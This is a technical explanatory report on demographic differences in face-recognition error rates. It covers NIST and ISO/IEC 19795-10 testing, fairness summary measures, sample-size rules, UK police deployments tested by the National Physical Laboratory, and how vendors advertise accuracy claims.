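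There is some evidence that developers can reduce these differences. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that each had a leading algorithm and had submitted at least four versions to NIST. Over successive versions, Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced all three of their ratios (region, sex and age), SenseTime's ratios increased, and the other four companies had mixed results. NIST's one-to-many slides also show a result where FPIR was no more than three times that of Eastern European women, compared with 200 times in the other example. Large differences are therefore common but not inevitable, so a buyer has to look up the results for the particular algorithm.

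Some of the measured ratios may be too high. A narrow group such as West African women over 65 has fewer photographs, so its estimated rate is noisier, and dividing one noisy estimate by another increases the noise. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries, and some countries may have more records that list one person under two names. Such records could hardly explain an FMR of 1 in 50, because about one in 50 supposed pairs of strangers would have to be the same person.

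Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face-recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5 in practice, which is far below NIST's figures. The Federation cites this as a personal communication and doesn't report which photographs, threshold or pairs it is based on, so it can't be compared directly with NIST's measurements.

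A stronger argument for accurate algorithms is that they can run at stricter thresholds. If an algorithm separates mated and non-mated pairs well, a stricter threshold adds few false non-matches. NIST advises setting the threshold to limit false positives in the group with the highest rate. For the Innovatrics algorithm, the FMR for Ghanaian-born men aged 20 to 35 would have to fall by a factor of about 22 to reach the nominal 1 in 33,000. A stricter threshold might not change the ratio between groups, but it would reduce the number of false matches in all of them.

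The effect of a higher false match rate (FMR) depends on the use. If a group's FMR is 20 in a million instead of one in a million, a phone owner in that group still faces little risk, but a search of a million faces from that group returns 20 false matches on average instead of one.

All of these ratios come from good photographs. Critics have faulted NIST for using images that are too clean to represent real conditions, and NIST replies that false match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good. Poor photographs might increase or reduce these differences, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers have not yet fully characterised the effect. A police force that searches with stills from security cameras therefore can't assume that NIST's ratios apply to its searches.

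## How group differences are summarised and how large a test must be

NIST divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes in its one-to-one results, so each algorithm has 50 false match rates. Comparing 20 algorithms would involve 1,000 rates, so testers condense them into summary measures. An algorithm can look good on one measure and bad on another. Dividing people into 50 groups also leaves fewer errors to count in each, which makes every rate less certain.

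### The standard for demographic tests

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795 makes reporting separate results for each group optional. Part 10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), sets requirements for tests that aim to measure differences between groups. It applies to technology, scenario and operational evaluations, and covers recognition errors, failures to enrol or acquire, comparison scores and transaction times.

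Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error rates, the measures of difference and the size of difference that matters. The plan must also explain how the tester will determine each person's group and control other factors, how many people the test needs, and why particular people were chosen for the mated and non-mated comparisons. It must state the accepted risks of finding a difference that isn't real and of missing a real one. A tester who has written this down can't easily switch to a more flattering grouping or measure after seeing the results.

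ISO advises testers not to work out a person's group from the photograph used in the test. For example, if a tester groups people by face width and the camera lens distorts some faces, the distortion could affect both the assigned group and the comparison score, creating a false link between them. If sex is one of the variables, testers must establish it by DNA or by asking people, and state which method they used.

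Testers who rely on existing records have less choice, and the records can be inconsistent. In NIST's one-to-many test database, the group totals add up to about 1,000 more than the number of people, because some people have photographs recorded under both sexes. NIST suggests that these people changed the sex they reported or that someone mistyped it.

The standard has a clause on choosing the threshold, and the reporting rules cover the policy for managing it. ISO defines "differential treatment" as acting differently towards people because of their demographic group. An operator who used different thresholds or software for men and women would be doing this.

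A conforming report must describe the test design, the intended application, the people tested and the differences between groups. It must also note where the test conditions do not match the intended use, since a mismatch may change the size of those differences.

Like Part 1, the standard has no pass mark. ISO leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The standard also gives no guidance on finding the cause of a difference. ISO published it in October 2024 and began revising it on 20 January 2025.

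### Four measures on the same rates

Suppose an algorithm has FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 per 100,000 in four groups at the same threshold. The simplest measures compare two groups at a time. The difference between the worst and best rates is 7 per 100,000, and their ratio is 8.

For more than two groups, ISO has two other measures. One divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n rates:

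geometric mean = (1 × 2 × 4 × 8)^(1/4) = 2.83 per 100,000

worst rate ÷ geometric mean = 8 ÷ 2.83 = 2.83

(The two values of 2.83 are the same only because of the numbers in this example.)

The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. For n groups with rates x₁ to xₙ and an average rate of x̄, the version with a correction for small n is:

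G = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j] ÷ (2n²x̄)

In the example, the six pairs of rates differ by 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 23. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the sum is 46. The average rate is 3.75, so the coefficient before the correction is 46 ÷ (2 × 16 × 3.75), or 0.38. The correction multiplies this by 4/3, which gives 0.51. Without the correction, the coefficient for four groups could not exceed 0.75.

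Gini coefficients from two reports are comparable only if the testers used the same version of the formula. NIST's table describes the coefficient as the average absolute difference divided by the mean, without the 2 in the denominator. Taken literally, this could give 1.02 for the example. NIST elsewhere gives the range as 0 to 1, so its calculation presumably includes the 2. The coefficients below use the corrected formula.

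Here are the four measures for the example and for three other sets of rates:

| FMR in each group, per 100,000 | Difference | Ratio | Worst ÷ geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 7 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 700 | 8 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 800, 800, 800, 800 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm in the second row has 100 times as many false matches in every group as the one in the first, but only the difference shows this. The third algorithm has perfect scores on all four measures, although it has more false matches than the first in three groups and just as many in the fourth group. The last algorithm also has perfect scores, although it is far worse than the third. In *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, Vemury and Howard (2022) give the extreme example of an algorithm that declares every pair of faces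 a match. They label it "Very fair", with an FMR of 100% for everyone.

A tester can also improve the score by merging groups. If the tester averages the rates of 1 and 8, and the rates of 2 and 4, the two merged groups have rates of 4.5 and 3. The ratio falls from 8 to 1.5 and the Gini coefficient from 0.51 to 0.20, with no change to the algorithm.

The geometric mean is a more stable point of comparison than the best rate because it depends on every group's rate. If the tester happens to measure the best group's rate as 0.5 instead of 1, the worst-to-best ratio doubles to 16, but the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean rises only from 2.83 to 3.36.

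### The search for a single fairness score

Each of these measures describes one error rate, so an algorithm still needs separate scores for false matches and false non-matches. Several researchers have proposed ways to combine the two scores. To illustrate, suppose the same four groups have FNMRs of 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, of the Swiss research institute Idiap, proposed the Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020). They objected to comparing separate DET curves for each group, so their formula takes the largest difference between any two groups in each error rate at a single shared threshold:

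FDR = 1 − [α × largest difference in FMR + (1 − α) × largest difference in FNMR]

A score of 1 means no difference between groups. The user chooses a weight α, between 0 and 1, to set how much false matches count. With α at 0.5, the example scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.00007 + 0.5 × 0.02), or 0.9900. If the worst group's FMR rose tenfold, to 80 per 100,000, the score would fall only to 0.9896, because FMRs are so much smaller than FNMRs.

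Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, found the same problem in real data. They hand-copied the error rates of 126 algorithms on eight demographic groups from the mugshot results in NIST's 2019 study. More than 95% of the FDR scores were between 0.9 and 1. In the median case, false matches accounted for half of the measured unfairness only when α was at least 0.99. A user who set α to 0.5 to weight both errors equally would in effect have measured only false non-matches.

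NIST scientists had proposed another measure, the Inequity Rate, which multiplies ratios instead of adding differences:

Inequity Rate = (worst FMR ÷ best FMR)^α × (worst FNMR ÷ best FNMR)^(1 − α)

In the example, with α at 0.5, this is the square root of 8 × 3, or 4.9. Ratios avoid the problem of scale, and the 126 algorithms scored between 2.4 and 26.4. But the measure has no upper limit, which makes a score hard to interpret, and it is undefined if any group has no errors.

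Howard and colleagues offered a third measure, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

GARBE = α × Gini of the FMRs + (1 − α) × Gini of the FNMRs

The example scores 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.33, or 0.42. On the 126 algorithms, GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. It was the only one of the three measures to meet all the team's criteria, which were that both error rates contribute sensibly, that the scale has recognisable reference points, and that the score can be calculated even when a group has no errors. This is not surprising, since the team wrote both the criteria and the measure. The criteria are reasonable, but they concern how easily people can interpret a score rather than how well it reflects the harm that errors cause.

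None of the three scores shows whether an algorithm is accurate, so Howard and colleagues plotted GARBE against overall FNMR and discarded every algorithm that did worse than another on both measures. This left 9 of the 126. One from Didi had an FNMR of 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54, while one from Intellifusion had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. The plot doesn't show which of these is better, and the team left that choice to the system's designers.

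The choice of α also depends on the use. A US study of online identity checks, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), covered only false negatives because the researchers wanted to know whether the checks kept some groups from government services. This is like setting α to zero, which suits that question, but assessing fraud would also require the false match rates.

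### What NIST and ISO chose

In July 2022 NIST published a draft report on these measures, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NISTIR 8429). According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST added two criteria to the three from Howard and colleagues and found no measure that suited its results perfectly.

One difficulty was how to treat very low error rates. Suppose one algorithm has FNMRs of 0.01% and 0.1% in two groups, and another has 2% and 3%. The first is far more accurate for both groups, but a ranking by ratio would put the second ahead, because its ratio is 1.5 and the first's is 10.

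NIST's leading candidate for summarising group differences was the highest group error rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. NIST calculated this separately for false non-matches and false matches. Almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but scores for false matches ranged from a little over 6 to more than 300, a contrast that a combined score would have obscured.

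The results also show how a company can choose a favourable comparison. Corsight announced that its algorithm had an equal FMR for men and women between the black and white test groups. The algorithm's worst FMR across all of NIST's groups was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both can be true because Corsight's comparison covered far fewer groups.

ISO also moved away from a combined score. The standard's two editors, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, had both worked on GARBE, but by November 2022 Vemury and Howard reported that the draft deprecated aggregate measures. The published standard describes how to calculate them only in an informative annex. NIST says the standard mandates the Gini coefficient and the worst rate over the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that it prescribes no single fairness score. This fits the rule in Part 1 against single-number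 summaries, and it means nobody has to agree on a value for α.

Some researchers think comparisons between groups shouldn't start with error rates. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023), by Kotwal and Marcel, proposes three measures that use the comparison scores instead. Two groups can have the same FNMR at one threshold even though one group's scores lie much closer to it, so a slightly stricter threshold would affect that group more. ISO's standard also includes measures of score differences. These can give early warning of such a problem, but a buyer can't tell from a gap of, say, 5 points on a developer's private scale how many more people the system would reject.

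### How many errors are enough

Every measure so far treats the error rates as known, but a tester has only estimates, which are poor if the test produced few errors. Two rules of thumb in Part 1 of ISO's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) show how poor these estimates are.

The Rule of 3 gives an upper limit on the true error rate when a test produces no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is 1% or less.

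Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and advises using the rule of three when there are at least 30 trials. For ten trials, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule gives 30%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 in the rule is replaced by 6.9.

The rule also gives the smallest test that can support a claim. To show that an FMR is at most 0.1%, a tester needs at least 3,000 independent comparisons, and more if any of them produces a false match. With 30 false matches in n comparisons, the upper limit on the FMR is about 41/n, so the same claim would need about 41,000 comparisons.

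The Rule of 30 applies when a tester wants to estimate an error rate rather than put a limit on it. With 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 false non-matches in 3,000 comparisons give an FNMR of 1%, so the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. The rule works because the standard deviation of an error count is roughly its square root. For 30 errors that is about 5.5, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations, or 9 errors, which is 30% of 30.

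Greater precision requires observing more errors. ISO puts the number at 11 for a margin of 50% and 260 for a margin of 10%. Iyer warns testers not to take the rule of 30 to mean that they should keep testing until they have seen 30 errors, because they would then not know the size of the test in advance. They should instead set the size by dividing 30 by the error rate they expect.

### The cost of 50 groups

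The nominal FMR in NIST's demographic table is 0.00003. Suppose a tester wants to check whether an algorithm achieves this rate in each of the 50 groups. Strictly independent comparisons need two new people each time, so the requirements are:

| | One overall rate | 50 separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule of 3:** comparisons with no false match | 100,000 | 5 million |
| People | 200,000 | 10 million |
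| **Rule of 30:** comparisons | 1 million | 50 million |
| People | 2 million | 100 million |

Even NIST's 2019 study had only 8.49 million people.

A group with a higher error rate needs fewer comparisons to produce 30 errors. For the top algorithm in March 2025, 30 false matches would take about 450,000 comparisons in the group with the lowest rate and 1,500 in the group with the highest. The highest error rates are therefore the easiest to measure, if the tester has enough people from the groups concerned.

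False non-matches are more common than false matches, so measuring them takes fewer comparisons. At an FNMR of 0.2%, the Rule of 30 requires 15,000 mated comparisons per group, or 750,000 for all 50 groups. Each comparison should use a different person, and the tester needs two photographs of each person. NIST's table breaks FNMR down only by region of birth.

Testers compare everyone in a group with everyone else in it, rather than recruiting 100 million people. A group of 1,415 people gives about a million different pairs, so fifty such groups would need only about 71,000 people. But these comparisons reuse the same faces, so they are not independent, and Iyer says the Rule of 30 then has no mathematical justification.

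### Repeated attempts by the same people

A system fails more often on some people than on others. ISO cites work by Doddington and colleagues, who gave the extreme cases animal names. "Goats" have an unusually high FNMR. "Lambs" have references that are involved in a disproportionate share of false matches, and "wolves" match other people's references unusually often.

Suppose 100 people each make ten attempts and the system produces ten false non-matches, an FNMR of 1%. If ten different people failed once each, a similar test with another 100 people would probably give a similar result. If one person failed all ten times, the next test might include no such person, or two of them. ISO has a formula that takes this into account:

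variance of FNMR = [1 ÷ (n − 1)] × [sum of aᵢ² ÷ (m²n) − FNMR²]

Here n is the number of people, m is the number of attempts each made, and aᵢ is the number of times person i failed. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.3 percentage points if ten people each failed once and 1.0 if one person failed ten times. A tester who treated the 1,000 attempts as independent would get 0.3 either way. ISO warns against this and says that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts.

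False matches have the same problem, and it can arise from either of the two people in each comparison. If a group of 1,415 people produces 30 false matches in a million comparisons, all 30 could involve one man whose reference resembles many others. The count would satisfy the Rule of 30, but it would mostly reflect that man rather than the group.

Using each person more than once is still worthwhile. Extra attempts cost little once someone has come to the test site, and ISO says that comparing everyone with everyone gives a smaller uncertainty than using each person in only one comparison. The tester has to account for the connections between results when calculating the uncertainty.

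One way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap, which resamples the data. For the FNMR, the tester draws people at random from the test crew, with repeats allowed, until the new list is as long as the original. The tester includes all of a person's results each time that person is drawn. The tester then calculates the error rate for this list and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives a 95% confidence interval. For the FMR, the tester resamples the references and attempts as well.

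In the example with one person who failed ten times, about 37% of the resampled lists don't include that person, so the FNMR for those lists is zero. Other lists include the person two or three times, so the interval runs from 0% to 3%. If ten people failed once each, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

The bootstrap can't compensate for people who were never in the test. If nobody in a small group had a false non-match, every resampled list would also have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of zero, and the confidence interval would have no width. The Rule of 3 is better in that case because it gives an upper limit above zero.

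### The worst of many groups

When a test covers many small groups, the highest measured error rate is probably above that group's true rate, because the worst result is often partly due to chance. If an algorithm had the same true error rate in 50 groups and a test produced an average of ten errors per group, chance alone would typically give about 18 errors in the worst group and 4 in the best, a ratio of 4.5 where the true ratio is 1. With an average of 30 errors per group, the typical counts would be about 43 and 19, so the ratio would still exceed 2.

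Chance variation of this size can't explain a ratio of 358, the figure for the top algorithm in March 2025, but it could explain many smaller ratios. When a vendor's error rate for its worst group is twice the rate for its best, there may be no real difference between the groups, and the reader can't tell without the number of errors in each.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) adapted the bootstrap to this problem in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*. They resample people as before, but each time they record the largest deviation in any group. The distribution of these largest deviations gives a margin for how far any group could deviate by chance, and only a group outside that margin counts as different.

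They tried the method on simulated people who all had a true FNMR of 2.5% and made ten attempts each. These are the margins for a 95% confidence level, in percentage points:

| People in the test | 3 groups | 4 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,200 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With 400 people in six groups, a group's FNMR would have to reach about 6%, more than double the true rate, before the tester could call it different. Ratios performed even worse in the same test. Their margin was a factor of 536 because some groups had almost no errors to divide by. With 1,200 people, the margin fell to a factor of 2.8.

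Schuckers and colleagues also applied the method to 13,160 people in a public collection of mugshots, using an open-source model. The overall FNMR was 2.96%, and the margin for all groups together ran from 2.02% to 3.90%. The rates for White people (5.30%) and women (5.66%) fell outside this margin, while those for Black people, men and all three age groups fell inside it. The threshold gave an FMR of 10%, which is far too lenient for most uses, so the rates are of little use for judging a real system. But the test could still separate two differences that were too large to be due to chance from several that might be.

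A tester can also use half of the people to find the group with the worst error rate, then measure that group's error rate again on the other half. Chance results in the first half then don't bias the second figure. But each step has only half as many people, which usually leaves too few when the groups are small.

Merging groups makes each one larger but can hide differences within them. NIST combines several countries into regions such as West Africa to get larger samples, but it doesn't treat all of Asia as one group, because that would mix people who look very different. ISO requires testers to name the groups and the size of difference that matters before the test, so they must decide early whether to merge groups. A tester who wants to detect a doubling of the FNMR can work out how many people each group needs and drop any group that will never have enough.

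## From test results to deployed systems and advertised claims

The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested at least four face-recognition systems intended for British police, at least three of them on the same set of about 400 volunteers. Some demographic groups had only about 50 people, so those tests could detect only large differences between groups. Police forces and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, nevertheless cited the results when deciding how to use the technology.

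### Live recognition on the street

In live recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) tested the NEC algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces already knew from NIST's tests that the algorithm performed well and wanted to know how it performed in operation.

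In summer 2022, the volunteers walked past police cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, among crowds of roughly 132,000 people in total. The police saved the video, and NPL later ran it against 178,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' own photographs added and once without. The test therefore combined real street conditions with a record of who the volunteers were, which operational evaluations usually lack.

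NPL reports a true positive identification rate, which is 100% minus the false negative identification rate (FNIR). Converted to FNIR, the results were:

| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR, 178,000 images | Estimated FPIR, 10,000 images | Asian, Black and White volunteers with a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 21% | 0% | below 0.004% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | 0, 1, 0 |
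| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8, 22, 3 |

At the default threshold of 0.60, the study's headline figures are an FNIR of 11% and an FPIR of about 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. They come from a second run, in which NPL relaxed the face-detection settings for the London video. With the original settings, a force would have missed 15% of wanted people instead of 11% at the same threshold.

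At 0.56, two thirds of the people with false positives were Black, although Black volunteers made up 29% of the three ethnic groups. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and judged the false positive rate equitable, meaning that outcomes were broadly equivalent across groups. The study counts any difference that is not statistically significant as equitable, so a system is more likely to pass if the test is small. In the second run at 0.60, seven people had false positives, and all were Asian or Black. White volunteers made up 45% of the three groups, so seven people picked at random would include no White volunteers about 1.5% of the time. This calculation tests a pattern noticed after the results were known, so it is weak evidence of bias, but it is a good reason not to read "not significant" as "no difference".

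Crowding increased the miss rate. In the second run, the FNIR was 6% in Cardiff and 17% on the busiest day in Oxford Street. That day, the system missed 23% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 9% of taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter ones from the camera. Most of the volunteers under 20 came that day, so their higher miss rate can't be attributed to age alone.

Mansfield also searched for the same volunteers using still photographs, and the right person came first every time. Only 13 of about 4,000 searches gave the right person a score below 0.653, so a threshold of 0.653 would have given an FNIR of about 0.3%. On the street, at the slightly more lenient threshold of 0.64, the same algorithm's miss rate was 21%, about sixty times what the still-photograph result would have predicted. Even the street test was favourable in some ways, because the volunteers had been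 told not to look down at their phones and their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old.

South Wales Police, which had paused its use of live facial recognition, resumed it after the study, according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban*. The Metropolitan Police said the results gave it the confidence to resume too, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Perala (2023) quotes the South Wales chief constable, Jeremy Vaughan, as saying the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could mitigate through settings.

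South Wales Police and Big Brother Watch both claimed more than the results supported. South Wales typically used watchlists of about 1,000, for which the estimated FPIR at a threshold of 0.60 was only 1 in 60,000, so false alerts would have been rare for everyone. But the study found a significant age difference in misses. Big Brother Watch was right about race at the lenient thresholds, but at 0.56, 16 women and 17 men had false positives, which is no sign of a sex bias.

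### Searches of the Police National Database

Police also search for faces after a crime, using stills from security cameras, phones or doorbells. They search the Police National Database's roughly 19 million custody photographs about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the database's Cognitec algorithm on the volunteers' still photographs, with about 180,000 images enrolled.

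With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. With a threshold, the results were:

| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

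At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. The rate for White women is based on about one false positive in 800 searches, so the hundredfold ratio between the two groups of women is very uncertain, although the difference is clearly large. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the miss rate ranged from 2.1% for Asian people to 8.7% for White people and 13.1% for Black people.

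The Home Office told the public that, at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in "over 99%" of searches if that person is in the database. It added that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups. It did not name the setting, but in NPL's tests, finding over 99% required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Those thresholds also produced the bias, with an FPIR of at least 5.5% for Black people.

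Policing Insight also quotes the 99% figure and attributes it to a balance of high true identification rates and low false positive rates. The lowest FPIR compatible with that figure is about 2.7%, measured on a database roughly one hundredth the size of the real one. Under the formula for independent comparisons, an FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images would rise to 94% with 19 million. That formula may not hold for this algorithm, and the real database has a different mix of people, but NPL's false positive rates clearly can't be assumed to apply to searches of it.

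Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, before the results were published. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

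The forces treated this fall as a loss of effectiveness, but a potential match can be the wrong person. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the police's change was similar, either most of the lost leads were false, or real crime images score much lower than the volunteers' photographs, or both. The police could find out which by checking how many of the lost leads had identified the right person.

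The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every result. NPL did not test how well they do this. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

NPL also noted that a false match in such a search mainly affects the enrolled person it wrongly names. Who appears on the lists depends partly on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates when the searches were spread evenly across groups. When NPL reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose from 4% to 29%.

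The version of the Cognitec software that NPL tested was several updates old. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office chose an Idemia algorithm to replace it and planned an operational test for early 2026. NPL also tested the Idemia algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm has settings with high accuracy and "no significant demographic variation in performance", but gives neither the settings nor the error rates. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the searches, and expected this to begin by the end of March 2026.

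### The 2026 test of a second live system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested another company's algorithm on the 2022 street video. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments had used, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) was 11%, and three volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) judged the algorithm equitable at that setting but noted that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference between groups.

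At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences between groups were significant. NPL then applied guidance from the College of Policing, which suggests an FPIR below 1 in 1,000 for most live deployments:

| Estimated FPIR at threshold 50 | Everyone | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist of 18,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| Watchlist of 1,800 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

With the larger watchlist, the algorithm meets the guideline overall but fails it for Black women, which the overall rate alone would not show. NPL therefore judged it not equitable. The same algorithm passes at the same threshold with the smaller watchlist.

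The police's summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, says that NPL considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. It reports that group differences were not significant at 63 and 55, but omits the result at 50.

### Do NIST scores predict performance in the field?

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that high test scores do not reliably predict how deployed systems will perform, because the test images are too clean, the databases are too small, and the people in them are not representative of those the systems will be used on.

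Their point about images is the best supported, since NPL found a similar gap between still photographs and street video for one algorithm. Whether their point about size holds depends on how the system is used. NIST's 12 million faces are few compared with the hundreds of millions that some internet search services scan, but far more than a police watchlist of 10,000. They criticise NPL's volunteers as unrepresentative too, because the group included few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody younger, although police have stopped schoolchildren after live-recognition alerts.

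Canmetin and colleagues also cite an independent review that could confirm only eight of 42 matches from the Metropolitan Police's early trials as correct. That proportion can't be compared directly with a NIST accuracy figure such as 99.95% because, as in the casino example, even a system with a low FPIR can produce mostly false alerts if few wanted people walk past.

In NIST's defence, its images come from real government operations, many of the border photographs are poor, and it reports results for each kind of image separately. To explain why NIST tests software as shipped, without letting it adapt to NIST's images, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that the tests "seek to mimic operational reality". The phrase does not mean that the images resemble those from every place where the software might run.

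NIST doesn't offer its scores as a guarantee. Its 2020 test report states that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement, and Grother tells audiences that the benchmarks are not certification or procurement. The critics' complaint therefore applies mainly to vendors and police forces that treat a good NIST score as proof that a system will work once deployed.

To test how well NIST scores predict performance on the street, a tester could run perhaps ten algorithms with a wide range of NIST results on the same street video of known volunteers, with each algorithm's threshold set to give the same FPIR. If the algorithms with the lowest error rates at NIST also missed the fewest people in the video, buyers could use NIST's rankings to choose between products. Forecasting the number of misses would also require a consistent relationship between the two error rates, which the tester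 would have to confirm at new sites.

In NPL's tests, at an FPIR of 0.05%, NEC's algorithm missed 18% of volunteers and Corsight's missed 13%. These results are a start, but each FPIR is based on just two false alerts, and two algorithms are too few to test a ranking.

For searches after a crime, the best evidence would come from real crime images of people whom police had identified by other means, such as fingerprints. These images might still be easier to match than average, because they come from solved cases. Canmetin and colleagues want independent researchers to have secure access to such data. *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild* (Yeung and Li, 2025) warns that field trials on the public can themselves cause harm and interfere with people's rights. NPL reduced this problem by analysing only consenting volunteers, using video from deployments that the police were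 running anyway.

### What advertised claims leave out

Grother told Leonard (2018), in *Facial recognition*, that accuracy "cannot be stated as a single percentage". Some companies still give a single percentage, while others now advertise their rank in NIST's tests.

SAFR's *Wild Faces Whitepaper* claims 99.87% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs. In September 2025, ROC announced that it ranked third in the world, and first among Western vendors, at matching visa and border photographs. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that Idemia claims to rank first at searching 12 million mugshots and to have cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40%. Apple states that a random person has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID.

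| Claim | Threshold | Images | Population | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFR | Missing | News photographs | Missing | One combined figure |
| ROC | Set for an FMR of one in a million | Visa and border photographs | Missing | FNMR, in a chart |
| Idemia | Missing | Mugshots, visa and border photographs | Database size for mugshots only | Only the relative change |
| Apple | Missing | Missing | A random person, with exceptions | FMR only |

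The standard test on SAFR's chosen collection has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them mated. A score of 99.87% therefore means about eight errors, which could be false matches, false non-matches or both. Even if there were no false matches among the 3,000 non-mated pairs, the Rule of 3 would show only that the FMR is probably no higher than 0.1%. That limit is 1,000 times the FMR at which NIST compares algorithms on border photographs.

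Of the three vendors, ROC gives the most useful details, and readers can look up its result in NIST's tables. But its charts include only Western vendors, which excludes some of the strongest competitors. It also ranks algorithms for investigative searches of 1.6 million people by rank-one misses, which leave out false positives. ROC says its algorithms have "the same high accuracy" in every scenario, but that doesn't fit the March 2026 results described earlier, in which a newer ROC algorithm ranked ten places lower on turned heads than on mugshots.

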